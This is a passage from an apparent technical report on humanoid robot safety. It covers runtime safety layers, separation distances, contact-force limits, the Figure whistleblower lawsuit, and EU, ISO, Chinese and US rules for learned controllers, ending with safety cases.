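The assumptions therefore need their own evidence. Engineers can measure braking on a test bench and record how fast people approach without putting a robot near them. These measurements remain useful when the developer retrains the policy, because the filter's proof doesn't depend on the policy. Rare exceptions are still just as hard to rule out. If the proof assumes that nobody approaches faster than 0.5 metres a second, engineers need to record about 3 million encounters without an exception to show that fewer than one in a million breaks this assumption.

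## Can a separate safety layer protect people when the learned controller fails?

Engineers can extend the idea behind barrier filters to the whole robot by adding a safety layer, a system separate from the policy that can limit, replace or stop its actions. If the layer always worked, a bad policy would only be a nuisance, and how the developer trained it might seem irrelevant to safety.

### Policy, monitor, fallback and switch

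The usual design, called a simplex architecture or runtime assurance, has four parts:

- **Policy.** The learned network does the normal work. Engineers treat it as untrusted, meaning that it might request any action at any moment.
- **Monitor.** This checks a few measurable limits, such as the distance to the nearest person, preferably with its own sensors.
- **Fallback controller.** This performs only one or two simple manoeuvres, such as braking and sitting down, so engineers can test it thoroughly.
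- **Switch.** This connects either the policy or the fallback to the motors. After an alarm, the policy has no way to take control back.

The fallback works only from some states. If the box-mover is leaning forward in mid-stride with a heavy box at arm's length, the fallback may not work. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback still works, and Δ the time the monitor and switch take to react. The policy can safely stay in control only if every state the robot could reach within Δ is in R.

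If the learned policy makes one dangerous movement a day and the safety layer fails to stop one in 10,000 of them, a dangerous movement gets through every 27 years per robot, or every ten days in a fleet of 1,000. This assumes that the policy and the layer fail independently. If glare from a loading door causes 1% of the dangerous movements and always keeps the layer's monitor from detecting them, one gets through every 100 days per robot, about 100 times as often.

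### How far away a person must be

The monitor has to raise the alarm while the person is still far enough away. Standards for collaborative robots calculate this distance roughly as

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + Z

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the reaction time, T_s the stopping time, d_s the braking distance and Z an allowance for measurement errors. The standards normally assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second.

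Suppose the box-mover walks at 1 metre a second. Detecting a person takes 0.15 seconds, deciding and switching take 0.05, and braking takes 0.8.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps walking until the robot stands still | 1.6 m/s × 1.0 s | 1.6 m |
| The robot keeps walking until it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.2 s | 0.2 m |
| The robot brakes | 0.5 m/s on average × 0.8 s | 0.4 m |
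| Errors in the measured positions | Assumed | 0.1 m |
| **Total** | | **2.3 m** |

A robot that stops within one second when a person comes closer than two metres therefore meets its specification, but it starts stopping when the person is already 30 cm too close. For someone jogging at 3 metres a second, the required distance is 3.7 metres. It is longer still if the sensors track only the person's trunk, because an outstretched arm reaches well ahead of the trunk.

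Reducing false alarms also requires more distance. If the monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly sees a person in one out of 10,000, the robot stops unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. Requiring two such images in a row would nearly eliminate these stops if the errors were independent, but it adds a tenth of a second to the response and therefore 26 cm to the distance. Misses are seldom independent, since someone crouching behind a pallet may be invisible in every image. The chance of missing the same person three times in a row can therefore be much higher than the one in a million that independence would imply for a detector that overlooks people in 1% of images.

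Ceiling cameras can see areas that a robot's own sensors can't, such as the space behind a pallet. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls this approach "outside-in" safety and describes an autonomous forklift that uses it to run at full speed until a person enters the area. "Inside-out" safety uses sensors on the robot, so it also works where nobody has installed cameras. A robot that relies on ceiling cameras needs a safe response for when its connection to them fails.

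### Stopping without falling

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when communication broke down. Agility later put a safety computer on board, which can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision.

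A safety layer has little time to act once a humanoid starts to fall. If a 163 cm humanoid locks its joints while leaning by one degree, it topples roughly like a rigid rod. It passes 45 degrees after about a second and a half, and its head hits the floor at nearly 7 metres a second. If its joints go limp, it slumps instead. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap pets, toddlers or elderly people underneath.

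Machine builders classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest before cutting it, and a category 2 stop leaves it on. Digit has a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility Robotics also uses a communication protocol designed for safety signals, so that a stop command reaches the devices that must act on it.

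| Response | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and stand | Power and working balance for as long as someone is near | A shove or a later fault topples the robot |
| Stop, then kneel or sit | A few more seconds of balance and a clear patch of floor | The robot falls on the way down or pinches someone |
| Protective fall | Enough control to choose a direction and bend the limbs, plus padding | The robot lands on a person it has not detected |
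| Keep people at a distance | A barrier, or detection far enough away | Someone gets past the barrier, or the detector misses them |

Sitting is the best final position because a seated robot needs little or no active balancing. But if the box-mover needs two more seconds to sit down, the separation distance rises from 2.3 to 5.5 metres, and in a busy aisle the robot would spend much of its day sitting. A staged response seems more practical, with the robot stopping first and sitting only if the person stays nearby. Until it sits, the person's safety still depends on the robot keeping its balance. To keep the person out of reach of a fall as well, the separation distance would need to be about 3.9 metres, the original 2.3 plus the robot's height.

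A protective fall is a last resort. It can spare the robot's hardware and perhaps a bystander, but 66 kg still hits the ground.

### What Digit 5 and Gene.01 promise

Agility's Digit robots still work behind physical barriers at customers' sites. The company wants to remove the barriers with Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026. It is aiming for "cooperative safety", in which robots share a space with people but keep a safe distance. Collaborative safety goes further and lets a person and a robot handle the same object at once. Agility's Melonee Wise had earlier told Tech Briefs that no humanoid was yet even cooperatively safe.

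Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) adds that an independent safety controller on the robot can intervene without a cloud connection. This setup closely follows the monitor-and-fallback design.

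Despite the headline in Claims Journal, MoveTheNeedle.news wrote in November that cooperative safety was still "a development objective". The target for full commercial availability has also moved from early 2027, as reported in OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*, to the end of 2027.

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an earlier Digit passed a field evaluation at a customer's site by a test laboratory that the US workplace safety agency recognises. Agility therefore calls the robot "regulatory-approved", but acknowledges that such evaluations apply only to the site where they are done. The evaluation does not cover Digit 5. NVIDIA, which supplies Digit 5's safety computer, describes checks of Digit's safety software and AI against standards such as ISO 13849, with certification by an outside body still to come.

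Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in that time, the rule of three would only show a rate below about one per 22,000 hours. Because its Digit robots have worked behind barriers, those hours are poor evidence of how well a robot detects a worker walking up to it.

According to Robotics & Automation News, Generative Bionics' robot Gene.01 has independent systems for safety-critical control and a skin with sensors across the body that detect force, pressure, contact, temperature and nearby objects. The company says the robot can detect a person before touching them and then slow down or change its movement (Lrytas, *Pristatytas robotas su „oda“, galinčia užkirsti kelią nelaimei*, 2026).

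Whether that is early enough depends on the sensors' range. Suppose the skin detects a person 20 cm away, and an arm moving at 1 metre a second travels 5 cm before it reacts and another 10 cm while braking. The arm stops in time if the person is standing still. If the person is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the skin would have to detect them 55 cm away, so the two collide. Skin like this is therefore more useful for softening contact and covering spots that cameras cannot see than for stopping a walking robot.

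| | Earlier Digits | Digit 5 | Gene.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | Onboard safety computer, category 1 stop | Person detection, independent controller, avoiding, stopping or sitting | Sensor skin, independent safety-critical control |
| Work near people without barriers | No | Planned | Planned |
| Outside assessment | Field evaluation, valid for one site | Certification still ahead | Shipyard tests planned for early 2027 |
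| Availability | In use | First customers in the first half of 2027, general sale by the end of the year | Launch planned for 2028 to 2030 |

### Limits on contact force and the lawsuit against Figure

If contact is possible, ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, limits how hard a robot may hit or press each part of the body. The limits are based largely on when people begin to feel pain. A robot may press on the chest with up to 140 newtons and on the face with up to 65. A brief blow to the chest may reach 280 newtons, but there is no such allowance for the head.

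Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body as a spring of stiffness k and assume that the spring absorbs all the energy of the collision. Then ½μv² = F²/(2k), and the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk), with μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

where m_H is the mass of the body part and m_R the effective mass of the robot. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kg and 25 newtons per millimetre. An arm counts with half its moving mass plus its load.

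| What hits the chest | Effective mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| An empty 8 kg arm | 4 kg | 0.93 m/s |
| The same arm with a 10 kg box | 14 kg | 0.55 m/s |
| The whole 66 kg robot with the box | 76 kg | 0.35 m/s |

The box-mover's walking speed of 1 metre a second is nearly three times the last figure. Limiting arm speed does not help when the robot falls. The limit for the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules, but a 66 kg humanoid toppling from upright releases about 530 joules. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and would release more than twice as much.

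Weak motors are the simplest way to limit force, but a humanoid needs strong ones to recover its balance and to lift. Holding up Digit 5's maximum load of 22.7 kg takes 223 newtons, which is more than the limit for pressing on a person's chest. The robot therefore has to limit force by measuring it or detecting contact, and then reacting in time. This is a safety function with its own failure rate.

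How much force a humanoid can exert is also part of a legal dispute. On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California. He accuses Figure of dismissing several safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). He says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", according to *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025). His lawyers say Figure fired him in September, days after his clearest written complaints, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (OODA Loop) reports.

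Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* also reports allegations that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) deep gash into a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure weakened a safety plan after a funding round, having shown the original to prospective investors. According to the news aggregator AllMind AI, the company denies the claims, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and intends to contest the suit. As far as public reports show, no court has ruled on the allegations.

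Fracturing a skull typically takes thousands of newtons, far more than ISO/TS 15066 permits. But a strong robot can be acceptable if something reliably keeps it from using its strength on people. The allegation about the refrigerator door is more revealing because, if it is true, a malfunction produced a dangerous force and nothing stopped it. Outsiders would learn more from measurements with an instrumented dummy, including after simulated faults, than from either party's account.

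### Detectors for unfamiliar input

A distance monitor cannot detect that the policy is about to make an error with a box, so developers add detectors that warn when the policy's input looks unlike its training data. A lower alarm threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms.

The red-teaming method of Majumdar and colleagues flags about 35% of ordinary images for a policy that succeeds 65% of the time. They used it to predict success rates, not to stop a robot. If it were used as a live alarm, it would interrupt about a third of routine tasks, including many that would have succeeded.

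Sun and colleagues' monitor for the Unitree G1 is closer to what a safety layer needs, because it predicts whether the robot can still stop safely. But a monitor is most needed in unfamiliar conditions, and in simulation this one's miss rate rose from 11% to 25% when floors could be grippier than usual.

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose the box-mover makes 10,000 movements a day, one of them dangerous, and the detector misses 11% of dangerous movements and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises about 100 false alarms a day and misses a dangerous movement every nine days on average. If each false alarm delays the robot by 30 seconds, the robot loses 50 minutes a day. Someone will eventually ask to raise the detector's threshold to reduce these delays.

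Switching to the fallback can also do harm. In He and colleagues' test of a four-legged robot, the fallback policy spoiled about half as many runs as it rescued.

For its AI safety functions, Agility wants to measure how often models fail and how well it detects those failures, and to keep monitoring deployed robots for unanticipated conditions. The training method affects how easy such conditions are to detect. Video recordings don't provide the range of box weights covered in training, but simulator settings do, so a robot trained in simulation needs only a wrist sensor and a single comparison to flag a box that is too heavy.

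### Where the training method still matters

When a robot arm is bolted to the floor behind a laser scanner, the way its controller was trained has almost no effect on whether people get hurt. The scanner does not use a learned model, cutting the power is safe, and engineers can replace the controller every week without changing the scanner or the power cutoff. A humanoid that shares an aisle with people lacks most of these advantages.

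Before it powers down parts of itself, a robot has to recognise that it is facing a human and "not a stone pillar", as an interviewee in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* puts it. The safety layer's person detector is usually a neural network too, so it matters whether its training data included people crouching, in wheelchairs or behind stacked boxes. The detector is easier to test than the learned controller because its output doesn't change what was in front of the camera. Engineers can therefore replay the same recorded encounters after every update and count how many people it misses.

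When a safety computer orders a humanoid robot to stop, a controller still has to move the feet to keep the robot from falling. If that is a learned whole-body controller, like the one NVIDIA describes for Digit, the safety layer can be no more reliable than that controller. For example, if the safety computer fails once in a million demands and the robot falls in one stop out of 1,000, the whole chain fails about once in 1,000 demands. A more reliable safety computer would barely lower that rate.

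Under those numbers, how often the robot falls also depends on how often the policy triggers a stop. A robot that has to stop once a day falls every 1,000 days, and one that has to stop 100 times a day falls every ten days. Erikk Cass of iMerit says in Koetsier that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decision-making has already gone wrong.

Engineers can test the stop itself on hardware. By the rule of three, 3,000 stops without a fall would show a fall rate below one in 1,000. At two minutes per stop, that takes 100 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million would take more than 11 years on one robot, and retraining the balance network would restart the count. A developer can avoid the restarts by keeping a separate stop-and-sit controller that never changes. That controller still has to take over from whatever posture the robot is in, and a policy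 that learned to walk with long, fast strides may leave the robot in a state from which the controller cannot recover. Wheels or a wide base would do more to prevent falls, but the robot could no longer go everywhere a person can.

Some harm also involves no unusual distance, speed or force. A robot handing someone a cup of water moves the same way whether the water is at 20 or 80 degrees, so a monitor that checks only movement can't distinguish a safe handover from one that scalds the person. Engineers could add a temperature limit, using readings from a skin like Gene.01's, but that wouldn't detect bleach in a cup or nuts in a biscuit given to someone with an allergy. Engineers can write a rule for each danger they think of, but for the rest the person depends on what the policy has learned about things like bleach and allergies. The policy is more likely to get that knowledge from recordings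 and its underlying language model than from a physics simulator.

In some tasks, no simple fallback is safe. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, for example to help an elderly person out of bed, which they say is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. Such a task requires contact, so the robot can't keep a distance from the person. If the monitor raises an alarm halfway through the lift, stopping leaves the person hanging in the robot's arms, letting go drops them, and having the robot sit down may pull them to the floor. The robot has to finish the movement or reverse it gently, which takes much the same skill as the lift itself.

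## What do laws and standards require of humanoid makers?

A humanoid may need a learned balance controller to stop safely. In the European Union, who checks that controller before the robot goes on sale depends largely on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the law does not define.

### What the Machinery Regulation asks of a robot that can fall

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. It covers most powered machines with moving parts. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) notes that the regulation does not rely on the term "robot", but that robots nearly always fit its definition of machinery. The regulation exempts some products, including some household appliances, and a company selling a humanoid for housework might try to claim the appliance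 exemption.

The regulation sets essential health and safety requirements, which describe the result a manufacturer must achieve. Harmonised standards, which are European standards the EU has formally recognised, describe ways to achieve it. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements, and it ends with the CE mark on the product.

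Several of these requirements are awkward for a robot that has to balance:

- **Normal stop.** Once the machine has stopped, its motors must lose power. A standing humanoid would then fall over.
- **Operational stop.** The motors may stay powered if there is an operational reason, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the stop.
- **Emergency stop.** This must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It may trigger "safeguard movements", which could include sitting down.
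- **Power failure.** As under the old directive, losing power must not create a hazardous situation. Nothing the machine is holding may fall.
- **Stability.** The machine must be stable enough not to overturn. If its shape does not make it stable, the manufacturer has to provide a way to anchor it.

The maker of the box-moving robot could probably meet the first three by having the robot sit down before its motors switch off. The last two are harder, since a walking robot can't be bolted to the floor and will drop its box if the battery fails. When the state of the art cannot yet meet an objective, however, European Union law requires only that the manufacturer come as close to it as possible. A humanoid that can fall is therefore not automatically illegal, but an authority could reasonably ask why a wheeled base would not do the same job.

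Whether a humanoid can work without a fence also depends on whether the law accepts alternatives to physical guards. The planned revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk, would allow alternatives where guards are impractical. France objected at a meeting in April that this is incompatible with the regulation, according to the draft minutes (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). Others argued that guards should not be the only acceptable solution. For a machine's working parts, the regulation itself lists protective devices, such as sensors, as an alternative to guards, so it does not seem to rule out a humanoid that relies on detecting people.

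### When an outside body must check the robot

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses conformity itself and declares the result on its own responsibility. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. Products in Part A always require the involvement of a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess conformity. Manufacturers of products in Part B can do without one if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

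Humanoids are on neither list, but Part A includes two entries on machine learning. One covers safety components sold separately. The other covers machines with embedded systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirms that, under this second entry, the notified body examines only the embedded system and not the rest of the machine.

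A notified body could therefore approve the box-mover's person detector without examining the policy that swings the boxes. That makes sense if the safety layer can protect people from anything the policy does, but less so for dangers the layer can't detect, such as a scalding drink or a box that lands on someone's foot.

The learned whole-body controller is a borderline case. The regulation defines a safety function much as ISO does, and keeping the robot upright during a protective stop seems to fit that definition. A manufacturer might argue that balancing is part of the robot's normal operation and that only the stop command is protective. That argument is weak if the robot could fall on the person who triggered the stop, but the regulation doesn't resolve the question.

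### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

Most networks in commercial robots do not learn while they work. The developer trains them before installation, and their parameters stay fixed until the next update. The machine-learning entries in Part A apply to most humanoids if such networks count as self-evolving, and to hardly any if they don't.

Intertek (2025) argues that the stricter rules also cover networks trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen, because their behaviour came from learning, regardless of when the learning took place. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems and would gain from this reading. But its main argument is reasonable, since no one can read a frozen network's behaviour from its parameters either. The regulation's justification for the stricter rules, quoted by Mahler, mentions "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". The first two apply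 to a frozen network as much as to one that keeps learning.

The wording of the law suggests that not every system based on machine learning is self-evolving, because otherwise the words "self-evolving" would add nothing to the entry. The rules on risk assessment also refer to hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market. Mahler treats self-evolving behaviour largely as self-learning, but notes that the regulation does not explain how the behaviour has to evolve.

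The narrower reading seems to fit the text better, and the broader one seems to fit its purpose. For the box-mover, they have these consequences:

| Part of the robot | Does it ensure a safety function? | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen vision-language-action model that handles boxes | No, if a separate layer protects people | No outside body | No outside body |
| Frozen network that detects people and triggers the stop | Yes | Outside body | No outside body under this entry |
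| Frozen balance network that carries out the stop | Probably | Outside body | No outside body under this entry |
| Laser scanner with conventional software | Yes | No outside body under this entry | No outside body under this entry |

The reading matters less for person detectors that a supplier sells as separate components. Part B lists devices for detecting people, so even on the narrow reading the supplier needs a notified body unless harmonised standards fully cover the device. Part B does not list learned balance controllers, so on the narrow reading the humanoid's maker could assess them without a notified body, even though they are the learned part that is hardest to verify.

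Official guidance could help, but it is late. IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation* reports that the expert group approved four draft chapters on 5 November 2026, on topics such as vibrations and seat belts. The editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The European Commission told the expert group in April that the guide will not be binding, so the question may reach a court.

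A system that does count as self-evolving must meet further requirements, such as not acting outside its "defined task and movement space". Mahler asks how this would work when the user, not the manufacturer, decides what a robot does and where. The difficulty is greatest for a vision-language-action model, whose selling point is that it accepts new instructions. A maker might set physical limits, such as a maximum speed and a set of rooms, and leave the tasks open, but it would then have defined only the movement space and not the task space.

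### Certificates and weekly updates

Under type-examination, the most familiar route, the notified body examines the design and a specimen of the robot and issues a certificate for up to five years. The manufacturer must report every change that may affect safety and get additional approval for each one. A manufacturer that retrains a certified balance network every week would need up to 52 approvals a year.

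A second route, full quality assurance, may suit such a company better. The notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's system for designing and testing its products. The manufacturer must report intended changes to that system, such as a new way of testing updates. This route allows faster updates, but the safety of each update depends on the company's own test procedure. A third option is to certify a separate stop-and-sit controller that never changes, and update only the policy.

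### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk regime

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some AI that protects people from machines. Manufacturers would have had to meet these requirements as well as those of the Machinery Regulation. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved machinery to a different part of an annex to the AI Act, where only a few of the act's provisions apply directly.

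In exchange, the European Commission has to write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by an existing law and that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect both the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

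The official reason is simplification. The European Union argues that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps" and that machinery needs rules suited to its sector. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two.

Mahler found that the two laws partly overlapped, since both required records, but of different things and for different periods. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, and the AI Act requires event logs to be kept for at least six months. The risk of two separate inspections was already limited, because the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had concluded in 2025 that a machinery body could also check the AI Act's requirements without full designation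 under that act. The change therefore saves manufacturers more work on reconciling the two sets of rules than on inspections.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the transfer leaves workers' safeguards unsettled until August 2028. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record to show why. Until the new requirements arrive, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act and benefit from a presumption of conformity. The confederation replies that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

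Part of the limbo would exist even without the transfer, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products did not yet apply when machinery was moved out. They were due to start in August 2027, but the regulation that moved machinery also postponed them to 2 August 2028 for all products. If the delegated acts arrive on time, machinery will get its AI requirements no later than toys or lifts do. But if they are late, machinery will have none in the meantime, whereas the AI Act's rules would have started automatically under the old arrangement. The content of the delegated acts is also undecided, and EUROGIP agrees that the effect of the change depends on it.

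The Machinery Regulation already limits what self-evolving systems may do, and requires that people can correct them and that their safety decisions are recorded, so Ståhl and Romani slightly overstate the gap when they write that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The forklift example lacks such a record, which the regulation would require if the brake's network counts as self-evolving. But the regulation has nothing like the AI Act's article on data, which requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. For a policy trained on video, an assessor could use such a rule to ask how many clips show a person stepping in front of the robot. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a balance controller trained in a simulator without a fixed dataset.

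The dispute over frozen networks also affects whether the new AI requirements apply. Mahler explains that AI in a machine is high-risk under this part of the AI Act only if the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment. The delegated acts will cover only high-risk systems. If a frozen balance network is not self-evolving, it may need neither assessment by a notified body nor compliance with the new AI requirements. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offer a general method for classifying systems and allow for more detailed guidance on individual sectors.

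The unions also fear a narrower definition of "safety component". Under the 2026 regulation, AI meant only for automation, convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function, and a humanoid maker could describe almost any control policy that way. But the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, whatever their purpose. A network that keeps a 66 kg robot upright next to a worker seems to be such a component.

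### ISO 25785-1 and its neighbours

The European requirements do not specify how stable a humanoid must be or how to test this. ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for robots with "actively controlled stability", is meant to fill part of that gap for industry. It covers both wheeled and legged robots.

In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that the responsible committee had begun consulting its members. A draft for a wider international vote normally comes next, followed by publication, so the standard is very unlikely to be ready when the Machinery Regulation starts to apply in January 2027. Even after ISO publishes it, the standard would become harmonised only if European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission listed it.

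Its scope is narrower than the sales plans of most humanoid companies. An industrial environment here means a workplace where the public is excluded or has restricted access. A warehouse qualifies, but a shop floor with customers does not, and neither does a home. Among the other exclusions are:

- robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, which would include a humanoid steered by remote control to collect training data
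- hazards from extreme conditions, such as work in a freezer
- hazards from specific hygiene requirements, so the standard alone would not be enough for a fish-packing hall
- hazards from dangerous loads, such as acids or molten metal.

Part 1 also covers only the robot itself. Part 2 will cover its integration into a particular application, where many of the box-mover's risks arise, such as those from wet floors and passing workers.

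ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, is long established, and its 2025 edition also covers robots that share a space with people. It was written mostly for robot arms, so it helps with the speed and force of a humanoid's arms but not with what the legs should do during a stop.

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that physically support or carry a person. It comes closer to covering a humanoid in the home, and it treats instability as a hazard. But the IEEE study group's search for test methods suggests that neither standard gives a manufacturer a recognised way to show that a learned controller will keep a robot from falling.

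| Where the box-mover works | Closest standard | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced warehouse aisle | ISO 10218, later ISO 25785-1 | Balance, until ISO 25785-1 appears |
| Warehouse aisle shared with staff | The same | Balance, and people within reach of a fall |
| Shop with customers | ISO 13482, in part | The public is outside the scope of ISO 25785-1 |
| Home | ISO 13482 | No recognised test of learned balance control |

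### China's targets and America's general duties

China is trying to write standards for humanoids while the industry is still young. Its industry ministry called for a system of standards in its 2023 guidance on humanoid robots, and a draft from August 2026 calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028. This could give Chinese manufacturers detailed rules sooner than their European competitors, who are still waiting for a first standard on balancing robots.

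The number of standards is a poor measure of safety, though. A hundred standards could include dozens on joints, batteries, data formats and terminology, which help suppliers build compatible parts but don't show whether a robot will fall on someone. Under Chinese law, products must meet mandatory standards, but companies can choose whether to follow recommended ones. Five mandatory standards on falls, contact force and stopping would probably protect people better than 95 recommended ones on components.

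In the United States, by contrast, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guards, and on an employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. This duty falls on the warehouse owner rather than the robot's manufacturer. The owner will usually cite voluntary standards, including the American version of ISO 10218, as evidence of reasonable care.

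OSHA also requires approval for many kinds of electrical equipment, usually from a test laboratory that it recognises. One such laboratory did Digit's field evaluation. Field evaluations can reveal a dangerous power supply or a faulty emergency stop, but no American rule requires the laboratory to estimate how often a learned policy endangers people.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is responsible for humanoids sold to households, but it does not approve them before sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it, generally within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. Injured people can also sue. The threat of a large award gives manufacturers a reason to test carefully, though it works best on companies with enough money to lose.

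An American company can therefore start selling sooner and with less paperwork than a European one, which has to prepare its evidence first. The difference may be small for frozen networks. If the narrow reading prevails, a European maker will also be able to sell a humanoid without anyone outside the company examining its balance controller.

### Which evidence counts

None of these regimes has clear criteria for accepting a simulation of a humanoid as evidence.

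| Regime | Simulation | Physical tests | Field data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Not named in the rules on technical files or type-examination | A real specimen for type-examination | No fleet record needed before sale, but safety records for authorities afterwards |
| ISO 25785-1, committee draft | ISO's public summary is silent | Silent | Silent |
| ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | No criteria for judging a simulator | The main method, along with measurement and inspection | Observation of the robot at work, but no minimum fleet record |
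| China's standards programme | Left to the individual standards | Left to the individual standards | Left to the individual standards |
| US workplace rules | Silent | Laboratory approval of electrical equipment | Employers report deaths and the most serious injuries |
| US consumer rules | Silent | No compulsory test specific to humanoids | Companies report dangerous defects |

In the EU, the manufacturer's technical file must contain the results of "design calculations, tests, inspections and examinations". Simulated tests could count as design calculations, but the EU sets no accuracy criteria for them in these rules, unlike in its rules for automated vehicles. Simulation also cannot replace the physical robot in a type-examination, because the notified body has to examine a specimen and can request more specimens for its tests. If a manufacturer assesses its own robot, no outside body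 has to test it.

How a developer trained the policy affects one part of the file. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the "data, development, testing and validation processes used". A simulation-first developer could submit the ranges of friction and box weight it used in simulation, and a data-driven developer could describe its recordings, since the regulation doesn't favor either approach.

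Authorities can also demand the source code of safety software if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as "unambiguous and understandable to humans". This definition fits the C++ that Figure's balance network replaced, but not the network's parameters. Even if Figure handed over the program that runs the network, the authority would still not know how the robot responds to a shove.

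Field data may become more important after 2028. The Machinery Regulation already requires a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and a year of decision records for self-evolving systems, but manufacturers only have to show these records to an authority that gives a reason for asking. If the delegated acts carry over the AI Act's rules on monitoring and incident reports in full, those rules could provide the service records that humanoids lack, but only for high-risk systems.

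Until then, each notified body must carry out "appropriate examinations and tests" without a harmonised standard, so it has to decide for itself what is appropriate. One body might accept ten million simulated bumps and 50 shoves in a harness, while another might insist on 3,000 real stops. The manufacturer chooses which body to apply to, but a body that refuses a certificate has to inform the others.

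## How would a complete safety case look under each approach?

Because there are no agreed tests for balancing robots, a humanoid maker has to explain why its own mix of simulations, trials and proofs is good enough. The usual way to do this is a safety case, which *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

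### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case branches like a tree. At the top is a claim about the whole robot, below it are smaller claims that together support it, and at the ends of the branches are test results and measurements. A worked case for a coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds warrants, which state what a step in the argument depends on, and defeaters, which record what could undo a claim. One branch for the box-mover might read:

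- **Top claim.** In this warehouse, the robot endangers a person less than once in a million hours.
- **Smaller claim.** When someone comes within 2.3 metres, the robot stops without falling.
- **Evidence.** Engineers triggered 3,000 stops during normal work, and the robot never fell.
- **Warrant.** The test floor is as slippery as the warehouse floor.
- **Defeater.** The battery was full every time, and the motors may respond more weakly when it is low.

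The claim could be false even if all 3,000 results are correct. Engineers can remove this doubt by repeating the stops with a low battery, or by having the robot sit down before its charge gets that low. If they do neither, the doubt stays in the safety case as a defeater that an assessor can see.

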